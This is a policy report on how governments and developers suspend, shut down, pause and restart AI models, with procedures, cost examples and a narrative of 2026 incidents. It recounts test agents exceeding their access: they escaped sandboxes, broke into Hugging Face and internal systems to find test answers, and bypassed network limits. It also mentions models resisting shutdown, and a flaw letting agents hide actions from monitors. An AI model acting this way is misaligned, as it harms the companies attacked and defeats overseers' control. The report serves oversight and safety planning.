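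The guidelines explain how a provider should prepare and respond, but the power to order a suspension comes from other rules. Where no other law sets the penalty, China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, allow regulators to suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. This gives a Chinese regulator a more direct route than Lutnick had, but the measures do not mention an expiry date or a deadline for review.

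A government can restrict the use of a program that no developer can withdraw, as China did with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns. The regulators could act quickly because the state controls those organisations, but such restrictions do not reach private users.

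California and New York have focused on getting information from developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, and New York's RAISE Act will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An official may learn of a danger within a day, but a report does not itself give anyone the power to withdraw a model. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China make frontier safety frameworks mandatory, which would give officials a written plan to enforce.

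### Can a fast order be fair?

Rasser proposes a new US agency with explicit emergency powers. After a credible report of an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to review the claim and could then impose a temporary order. Independent experts would check the finding, and the agency would have to issue a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The proposal assumes that an agency can act quickly and still protect the company's rights.

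**Urgency can justify acting before a hearing.** US courts have long accepted this. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to seize and destroy food it considered rotten without first hearing the owner, who could sue afterwards. The argument is stronger for withdrawing a hosted model, because the developer can switch it back on, while the city could not restore destroyed food. But urgency only justifies postponing the hearing, and it has to be real. The public evidence from June doesn't show that attackers were using the bypass.

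Rasser's proposal may be too slow for the worst cases, because a model could stay available to attackers during the 72-hour review. An agency could instead impose a narrow restriction immediately and review it within 72 hours. For lesser dangers, Rasser suggests milder steps, from a patch with monitoring to narrower access.

**The government should tell the developer how a jailbreak works, even if it keeps the technique from the public, because the developer has to fix the flaw.** Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and details of how a spy agency confirmed it might reveal the agency's methods. The government could give the full evidence to a few of the developer's staff with security clearance and publish a summary that omits the technique. Courts already read classified evidence in private, although this makes it harder for the other side to respond.

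**An agency can write down its reasons even in a hurry.** It could state in one page what it found, what harm it expects and what would end the order. Lutnick's letter included none of this, so Anthropic had to learn the conditions for its models' return in negotiations. An official who has only an hour might get the reasons wrong, so the agency should be able to correct them later.

Agreed measures of severity would make such reasons easier to write and check. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. The government might have scored it differently, but the two sides would at least have had to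 say where they disagreed. Since developers have an interest in low scores, an independent body should do the scoring.

An expiry date limits the harm from a mistaken shutdown order. Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown causes 5 units of loss a day. A false alarm would then cause 15 units if the order lapsed after three days and 90 if it lasted 18. But automatic expiry could also return a dangerous model to the market because officials were slow to act. The agency should therefore be able to renew the order on new evidence, which requires staff. Rasser counts about 30 staff at CAISI, the body he would build the agency on. If the agency had too few experts, it might renew orders without examining them.

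His 30-day limit would not have ended the June suspension sooner, because the government lifted its controls after 18 days. But Anthropic would have gained written reasons, an independent check of Amazon's claim and probably a narrower restriction.

**Judicial review has to come quickly enough to affect the outcome.** Legion sued 11 days after the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A case that took months would have ended too late to help the company's customers. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, and few can assess a jailbreak. But they can quickly decide whether a statute allows the order and whether the agency followed its own procedure. A court could appoint an independent expert to address the technical question.

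These protections mostly help the developer. In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence but gave its customers no way to request an exception. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and had to go to court to be heard. An emergency law could let users apply directly to the agency and give priority to services on which lives depend. It could also require the agency to consider a temporary exemption for customers whose identity the developer has already checked. Most users would still get no warning, because announcing a withdrawal in advance would give attackers time to use the model first.

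## Shutting a model down

A shutdown ends all running copies of a model and all access to it, temporarily or permanently. Companies and officials often use the word for smaller steps, such as removing a model from an app, so anyone who orders a shutdown has to specify which of four actions they want.

### Four meanings of the word

| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| End user access | Requests from customers | The developer's internal use, and access by other routes |
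| End all running copies | Every copy that computes answers, including those behind the developer's own agents | Training; anyone with the weights can also start a new copy |
| Stop training | Further changes to the model | Use of every version already saved or released |
| Delete or lock away the weights | New copies made from that file | Copies that servers have already loaded, and files held elsewhere |

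To shut a model down fully, the developer has to end user access and stop all running copies. The developer also has to stop training if the danger arises during training or if a new version might inherit the fault.

Company announcements can blur these differences. On 11 March 2026, OpenAI removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT but kept them in its API for developers. It plans to end standard API access to GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027 and then list the model's status as "Shutdown", although some customers may be able to keep using it by paying for dedicated capacity.

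O'Brien and colleagues distinguish removing a model from the market, cutting power to its servers, decommissioning it by destroying its data or equipment, and banning its return until an independent review approves it. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for toxic output, and that Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it.

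A company can also shut down a model it has never released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July. OpenAI later locked away the weights of the unreleased research model that had caused most of the damage, and delayed other training. OpenAI's products stayed available throughout.

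### A procedure for a planned shutdown

Developers already carry out several of the steps below, and O'Brien and colleagues propose others. We inferred the order from what each step protects.

| Step | Why it comes at this point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm authority | A forged or mistaken order would cause a needless outage | Practice: OpenAI is clarifying who can stop a run |
| 2. Stop new sessions | The number of unfinished tasks stops growing | Inference |
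| 3. Stop agents with tools and revoke their credentials | Agents can do damage before anyone reads their output | Practice: OpenAI did both in July 2026 |
| 4. Notify cloud partners | They may run copies that the developer cannot stop | Practice: Anthropic asked AWS to revoke Fable 5 |
| 5. Move dependent services to a fallback | They need the model until the substitute works | Proposal: O'Brien and colleagues |
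| 6. End the remaining copies | Essential services no longer depend on them | Inference |
| 7. Preserve logs and weights | The logs are complete only when the last copy has stopped | Practice for the weights; inference for the timing |
| 8. Verify that nothing still runs | A check made earlier could miss a copy that starts later | Inference |
| 9. Report | The developer can now say what stopped and when | Practice: OpenAI checks its legal reporting duties after an incident |

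Checking that a shutdown order is authorized should take minutes. A staff member can call the person who gave the order, using a known number, and check their name against the list of people authorized to give it. A second person should confirm any order that would affect the whole service, because an attacker could otherwise cause a major outage with one stolen account.

A developer shutting down a model needs to deal with agents before ordinary chat sessions because agents can send messages, change files or start other programs. An agent's passwords and access keys still work after its process is stopped, so another program could use them. The developer also has to look for scheduled jobs and programs that the agent started, since these can keep running without the model.

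Securing credentials and repairing systems is not enough if the agents keep running. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the internal service that the agents had misused. It then resumed the evaluations, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. An internal team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how extensively the agents were communicating.

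Cloud software commonly restarts a server process that fails, so staff must turn off automatic restarts before they shut down the remaining copies of the model. They should suspend automatic log deletion as soon as the procedure begins. Anything held only in a server's working memory disappears when the server stops, so staff have to save what they need for an investigation first.

To verify the shutdown, the developer can send a test request through every route and check that each one fails. A failed request at the public interface proves little about a copy on an internal research server, so the developer also has to compare the servers it has stopped with a complete list of hosts. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping records of who has access to the model, who holds the full model and where it runs.

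The developer may have to send the final report in parts, because California's 24-hour deadline for reporting an imminent danger could expire while staff are still looking for copies of the model. The developer can meet the deadline with a short notice and correct the details later.

### When an emergency reverses the order

If agents are attacking another company's network, the person on duty should stop them before confirming authority or arranging fallbacks. The developer can tell its partners at the same time, and a manager can review the decision afterwards.

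OpenAI has adopted a version of this rule for its research. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in that time, and 1,000 such agents can take 180,000.

OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes companies experimenting with layered systems that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the computing resources they need. Automatic shutdown is better suited to internal tests, where a false alarm delays some research, than to public services, where it could cut off a hospital's access.

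A developer should shut a model down before its fallbacks are running if leaving it on does more harm per minute than leaving dependent services with neither the model nor a substitute. Call these harms per minute *h* and *c*. If the fallbacks take *T* minutes to start, waiting causes *hT* of harm and an immediate shutdown causes *cT*, so the choice doesn't depend on *T*. For example, if *h* is 2, *c* is 0.5 and the fallbacks take 45 minutes, waiting causes 90 units of harm and an immediate shutdown causes 22.5.

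This calculation assumes that both harms build up steadily. But a model about to reveal a weapon design could do most of its damage in a minute, which strengthens the case for stopping it immediately.

### A hospital loses its model

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to sort patients' messages by urgency. The hospital receives 120 messages an hour, and a nurse can sort 20, so it needs six nurses to replace the model. Two are on duty, and others can arrive within 45 minutes.

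With an hour's notice, the hospital can call in four more nurses before the model stops, and no message has to wait. In an emergency shutdown, 90 messages arrive during the first 45 minutes, and the two nurses on duty can sort only 30. Six nurses can then keep up with new messages but cannot reduce the backlog of 60. A seventh nurse would clear it in three hours.

The greatest danger is that a waiting message describes a heart attack. If the hospital has kept a simple program that flags phrases such as "chest pain", the two nurses can read the flagged messages first. If the program flags one message in ten, they would have 9 to read in the first 45 minutes, which is well within their capacity. This protects many of the patients at greatest risk, but the program would miss urgent messages with unusual wording, so someone must still read the rest.

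O'Brien and colleagues suggest falling back on an earlier model, non-AI software or human operators. They want contracts to require fallback plans, and developers to contact safety-critical customers first. A second model from another company can also help, but not if it runs on the same cloud service or has the same weakness. In one of their scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to defeat another model's safeguards, and companies discuss whether to withdraw other models too. If they did, a hospital could lose both its main model and its substitute.

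Some uses are too dangerous for any fallback to make acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to limit the model's role from the start in uses such as deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. An electricity company could likewise let a model advise its engineers without giving it control of the switches.

### Copies in several companies' data centres

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets retirement dates only for the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service set their own dates, as does Microsoft for the models it hosts. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model at short notice over security or compliance problems. A partner can therefore retire a model earlier or later than its developer planned.

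To prepare for an emergency, the developer needs a contract that obliges each partner to stop its copies of the model, and a contact at each company who can act at night. If five partners each have an independent 95% chance of confirming a shutdown within an hour, the chance that all five do is 77%. A partner that doesn't reply may have stopped its copies without confirming it, so the developer should test access itself.

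The search also has to include versions that customers have fine-tuned. OpenAI retires these together with the model they are based on. A developer that follows the same rule in an emergency needs to know where each version runs, even if the customer has renamed it.

### Agents in the middle of a task

An agent that stops halfway through a task can leave a worse problem than one that never started. Suppose it has paid 300 of a company's 500 invoices. If nobody recorded which ones it paid, a replacement might pay those 300 again. Each agent should therefore record every completed action outside its workspace, and a person should check that record before the task resumes.

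In a planned shutdown, the developer can give trusted agents a few minutes to finish their current action or undo it. A suspicious agent should lose its credentials immediately, even if this leaves a task unfinished. Some of those credentials may belong to other people. In the July incident, the agents used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed on the internet. OpenAI had not issued these credentials, so it had to rely on others to revoke them.

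OpenAI counts the inability to shut down a model reliably as a loss-of-control risk. In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down or replace them, and Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges this as a safety risk. Shutdown controls should therefore run on systems that the model cannot reach, and staff should never rely on the model's own report that it has stopped.

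### Stolen or published weights

A developer cannot switch off a stolen or published copy of its model, so it has to ask hosting sites to remove the file and cloud companies to close accounts that run it. These measures make the model harder to use at scale.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider a related case in which an AI system spreads on its own. They suggest tracing the system through network addresses and requiring cloud, financial and online work services to check identities more strictly, so that it cannot easily acquire more resources. They warn that finding every copy could be effectively impossible if the system has spread to personal computers.

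Once others have a model's weights, deleting the developer's own copy would not help and could make defence harder, because the developer may need it to study the model's weaknesses or train systems that detect its output. The developer should store the weights securely instead, though they could still be stolen. OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and a rule that more than one person must approve access.

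Deleting a model's weights would prevent later theft or misuse if nobody else has a copy, but it would also destroy evidence and make a mistaken shutdown permanent. A reasonable compromise is to keep the weights in secure storage until investigators have finished, and then let an independent reviewer decide whether to delete them.

### Retirement with months of notice

Retirement is the planned end of access to an older model. The developer names a replacement and gives customers time to test it and arrange a fallback before access ends. Retirement frees computing power for newer models, and Anthropic reports that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

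| Type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, preview | Possibly as little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5-Cyber preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |

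OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but allows itself a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Anthropic gave customers about six months' notice before it retired Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but only 60 to 62 days for the retirements it announced in 2026.

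A hospital that needs four months to approve new software could replace a retiring OpenAI model in time under the six-month rule. Under a 60-day rule, it would have to test replacements continuously or choose a cloud platform with a longer schedule. Under either policy, it would not have time to prepare for an emergency such as the Fable 5 suspension, so it needs a fallback from the day it starts using the model.

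A developer can retire a model without shutting down every copy. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company formally retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying Claude.ai users. Others can request access through the API.

Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It interviews retiring models and records their preferences, though it does not promise to act on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi calls these steps better than anything he has seen at other AI labs but wants practical ways to keep using old models. Preserving weights makes later research and a return to service possible, but it does not help customers whose requests fail after a model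 is shut down.

The commitment makes no exception for a model that Anthropic withdraws because it is dangerous. Anthropic could still shut down such a model by ending access and stopping all running copies, but destroying the weights would break the commitment.

### Halting AI across data centres

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, ask what governments would need for a halt covering many companies and countries. Such a halt might have to restrict training, post-training (changes to a model after its main training), and the running of existing models, because a ban on training alone would be of little use if a dangerous model already existed.

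Some shutdown plans depend mainly on controlling advanced AI chips. Authorities would have to know where the chips are, inspect data centres and be able to restrict what the chips do. Inside a data centre, they could limit the connections between chips, install switches that disable them, or use external measurements to help identify the type of work the chips are doing. Authorities would also need to keep dangerous model weights from spreading and might have to restrict research that makes AI possible with fewer chips.

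Barnett and colleagues rate the technological readiness of 35 measures. They rate 15 as high, meaning that no technical hurdle prevents their use. Another 12 need significant work, and 8 lack even a working prototype. They consider restrictions at data centres and the tracking of chip shipments ready, but rate chips that report their own location among the least ready. Cutting power to a known data centre is therefore easier than finding all the data centres that matter. They also compare five plans for a halt, most of which rely on some measures with low readiness.

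Shutting down a dangerous system would be much harder if it spread beyond data centres. The paper mentions three measures as topics for research, but does not claim that they would work: cutting off parts of the electricity grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyberweapons. These measures could also disable hospitals and communications, so they would make sense only against an even greater danger.

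The most serious objection to a halt is that whoever controlled it could abuse the power it gave them. Barnett and colleagues want to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power, but they acknowledge that a halt would greatly expand international governmental authority over AI. The measures they list include tracking important researchers and monitoring their computers. Courts and shared international control might limit the risk of abuse, though they could also slow an emergency response.

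A halt would also delay benefits. Barnett and colleagues concede this but argue that many benefits of narrow AI systems would remain available. They add that early oversight could prevent the need for much more intrusive controls later. This argument is stronger for inspections and chip records than for constant surveillance of researchers.

The ratings are preliminary and measure only technological readiness. Espionage and the tracking of researchers rate as highly ready, but the ratings don't cover whether governments should use these methods or would agree to. A major country that refused to take part could continue its own development while the others stopped.

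TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a US bill from July that would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. The bill raised concerns about continuity for businesses that depend on the models. Developers would still have to test the mechanisms to find out whether they work.

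### Drills

Frontier developers don't appear to publish results of full shutdown drills. After the July incident, OpenAI ran its chain-of-thought monitors on the agents' earlier activity and concluded that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI is also building automated tests that simulate attacks on the isolation of its systems. These exercises test detection and containment, not how quickly staff can stop every copy of a model.

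O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff for likely incidents and for rare ones with severe consequences, including behaviour that nobody has identified in advance. In the simplest exercise, staff talk through the plan to find missing contacts or unclear authority. In a harder test, the developer would shut down the model in one region while other regions take over its traffic. It could time each step and check whether customers' fallbacks worked.

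A developer can use a scheduled retirement to test a complete shutdown with little extra disruption, because customers have already had time to move. The developer can try to stop every remaining copy within an hour. It could also ask a separate team to leave one harmless test copy running on an unlisted server. If the staff declare the shutdown complete without finding that copy, their verification has failed.

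Success in a few drills is weak evidence that a real shutdown would work. Even after ten independent drills without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%. Success on a weekday afternoon is also weak evidence that a shutdown would work on a Friday night, when a partner's usual contact may be asleep. Developers should therefore vary the time and the fault, and include some drills that staff do not expect.

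## Pausing and restarting

A pause is a stop in training, testing or use, with the intention to resume. Whoever orders a pause should specify on the day it starts what stops, what may continue, and what ends the pause.

If a pause order is vague about which runs it covers, staff will disagree about what to stop. If it is vague about what work is allowed during the pause, it may block the repair itself, because engineers often have to run a model to test a fix. If it sets no condition for ending the pause, a developer can restart when a launch date approaches, and nobody can show that it was too early. Cautious managers can also keep asking for one more test indefinitely, because no result would settle the matter. The US government's June letter on Fable 5, for example, set no such condition.

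A usable pause order might stop every run in which a frontier model can execute code, but let text-only tests and repair work continue. The pause could end once hired attackers have tried for 500 hours to get a model out of the repaired environment and failed, and a named reviewer outside the research team has accepted that result. These conditions are invented, but an outsider could check whether the company had met them.

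### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents shared discoveries by leaving messages on an internal service. According to OpenAI's first disclosure, they broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that the site might hold answers to the test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

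The test encouraged this persistence. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some agents already had the right answer but kept attacking because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during this test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

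The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, still unaware that its own agents had carried out the attack. Meanwhile, the agents were working their way into OpenAI's internal network, and on 19 July a security alert about that activity led OpenAI to begin stopping the runs. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

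OpenAI began to stop the agents eight days after they had broken into another company, which noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Even a well-written pause order would not have helped during those eight days, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to use it.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then decided for each workload what could resume.

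OpenAI had a separate reason to pause on 7 August, when it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra was not involved in the July attack, so fixing the faults behind that attack would not by itself have justified resuming work on Astra.

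OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Shepparton News asked OpenAI when the pause had begun but received no answer. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

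The next pause came after an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused other work on its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October without live internet access and announced this on 23 October.

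NDTV's wire report *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the September incident to the 2nd, almost certainly because a zero was dropped. OpenAI's report gives the 20th, and its October post, which ANI quotes, puts the restart "11 days" after the pause began, which also implies the 20th.

The 11 days may count from when OpenAI stopped the single run, not from the start of the wider pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to halt development to Friday, 25 September, which would mean the wider pause lasted about six days.

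| Pause | What stopped | What could continue | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs, from July | Frontier models that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | Products and some other research | A separate decision on each workload |
| Training for release, two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and product work | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring, with no stated pass mark |
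| Largest planned run, until 28 August | That run | Smaller runs and evaluations | "More evidence of alignment" |
| Most capable models, until 1 October | Training, evaluation and use with tools | Attacks on the training environment by OpenAI's own agents (inferred) | A check that the gap was closed, and further attacks on the system |

The hold on the largest run had the loosest end condition. On 26 August, OpenAI repeated that it was still collecting evidence, and two days later it restarted the run. The evidence may have been good, but OpenAI had not said how much it needed, so outsiders could not judge the decision.

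In September, OpenAI named two things it would do before resuming, which was an improvement. But the second was a round of attacks, which a company can complete whatever the attacks find. OpenAI told the press only that it would resume "when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The table's last entry under "What could continue" is an inference. OpenAI tested its repairs by using its strongest models to attack the training environment, so its pause on using such models with tools must have had an exception.

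None of these pauses stopped everything. OpenAI itself noted that the August pause did not halt all research.

Anthropic also found that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. In mid-August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This pause was narrower than OpenAI's because it stopped the activities most likely to cause another breach and let other training continue.

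### The evidence for each restart

After repairing the internal service that its agents had misused, OpenAI restarted cybersecurity evaluations in early July, before the attack. The company applied a different standard of evidence to later restarts.

| Restart | Causes repaired | New tests | Monitoring | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, early July | One known route blocked, exposed credentials removed, the service rebuilt | — | No monitoring of the agents' reasoning in these evaluations | — |
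| Training, August | Stronger isolation; more training against cheating and unauthorised access | Attacks on the research environment; smaller runs before the largest one | Compulsory for training and evaluations with tools, from GPT-5.6 Sol's level of capability upwards | METR and Redwood Research studied part of the July incident |
| Training, 1 October | Network gap closed, live internet access removed, software patched | Large-scale attacks by OpenAI's strongest models | Improved, along with the systems that stop a run | METR and Redwood published findings three weeks after the restart |

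(A dash marks a missing detail.)

The July repair covered only the route staff knew about. By August, OpenAI had also addressed the reasons agents looked for such routes, for example by rewarding models that recognise an impossible task and stop.

These measures did not prevent the September escape, which came 23 days after the largest run restarted, but they may have limited it. Monitoring raised an alert, and the agent got no further than a chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's limit for its most severe alerts is 30 minutes.

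OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect it if it did. The escape disproved the first assumption. Other runs depended on the same controls, so OpenAI had grounds to stop them too, even though their agents had done nothing wrong. OpenAI decided never to resume training the model that had escaped. The model had escaped even though its training had already penalised this behaviour correctly.

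Before the October restart, OpenAI used large amounts of computing power to have agents attack the training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI had kept a few connections open for services such as logging and authentication, and the agents found flaws in almost all of them, according to Business Standard. The company patched the software and tightened network security.

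This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in July, because the tests were designed to find unknown flaws and found many. But continuing to find flaws also suggests that more remain. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There may still be routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. A model that becomes more capable during training might also find a route that today's strongest models missed.

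Outside checks remained the weakest part. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood, which researches how to control AI systems, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Their analysis therefore excluded the warning signs in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, and the repairs.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's argument for the October restart still relied on monitors to catch whatever got past the isolation. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

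### Evaluators inside OpenAI

An evaluator who works inside a company can examine a restart before it happens. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what these organisations may see, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models in training.

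- Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developer, and whether monitors would detect such behaviour.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
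- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms give it some independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. But it may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

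Thezvi calls the four evaluators good choices but argues that they have much less access than an employee. Their projects are short, they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more.

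OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says it must balance access against security and confidentiality. That is a fair reason to keep outsiders away from customers' data, but a weaker one for not having any of the four projects check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is the most important gap for pausing and restarting. If OpenAI announced another pause, no evaluator would be responsible for confirming that the runs had stopped or that the company had met its conditions for resuming.

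### Restarting in stages

A developer that is unsure of a repair can restart a small part of the work first. Suppose, for illustration, that a repair has a 20% chance of failing, and that failure after a full restart would cause 100 units of harm. The expected harm of a full restart is 20 units. If the developer first restarts a small part for a week, a failure that week would cause 5 units of harm. If monitors have a 70% chance of revealing the fault before the full restart, the expected harm falls to 0.2 × (5 + 0.3 × 100), or 7 units. The trial week is worthwhile if the delay causes less than 13 units of harm.

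If the monitors had only a 10% chance of revealing the fault, the expected harm would be 19, and the trial week would prevent just 1 unit. The developer should therefore extend and test its monitoring before it restarts any training. One way to test it is to replay past failures. When OpenAI redeployed a model for long tasks inside the company, it repeated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. A replay can't show how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure.

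OpenAI followed parts of this approach in August by moving safety research to the new environments first and trying smaller runs before the largest. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, extends the principle, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, to the standard used in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal not yet reached. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

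The main weakness of a small restart is that it can miss faults that depend on scale. The July agents did much of their damage by pooling discoveries, which a trial with ten agents might not reproduce. Unauthorised communication also became more common as training went on, and the agents that caused most of the trouble had used an unusually large amount of reasoning. The stages should therefore increase the number of agents, the length of training and the reasoning allowed, preferably one at a time so that staff can tell which increase caused a problem. Each stage should also include some impossible tasks.

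### Pausing together

A developer that pauses alone may lose ground to competitors whose models have the same fault. To address this, *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses specified work, and the other developers receive a warning and pause related work too. The developers then analyse the capability, add precautions, and resume only after reaching set safety thresholds.

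The paper describes four versions of a pausing scheme. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. Developers could instead agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions, or all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to the two versions that rest on an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay their products looks like one. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defence that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of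 the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit technical development, though it exempts some whose benefits consumers share.

Developers can reduce the antitrust risk of pausing at the same time if each decides on its own whether to pause, based on published warnings. If they do share information, they could limit it to the danger and the test that revealed it, and keep release dates and prices secret from each other. They could also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge their plan. A legal duty to pause would avoid most of the problem, since the companies would be obeying a law rather than a private agreement.

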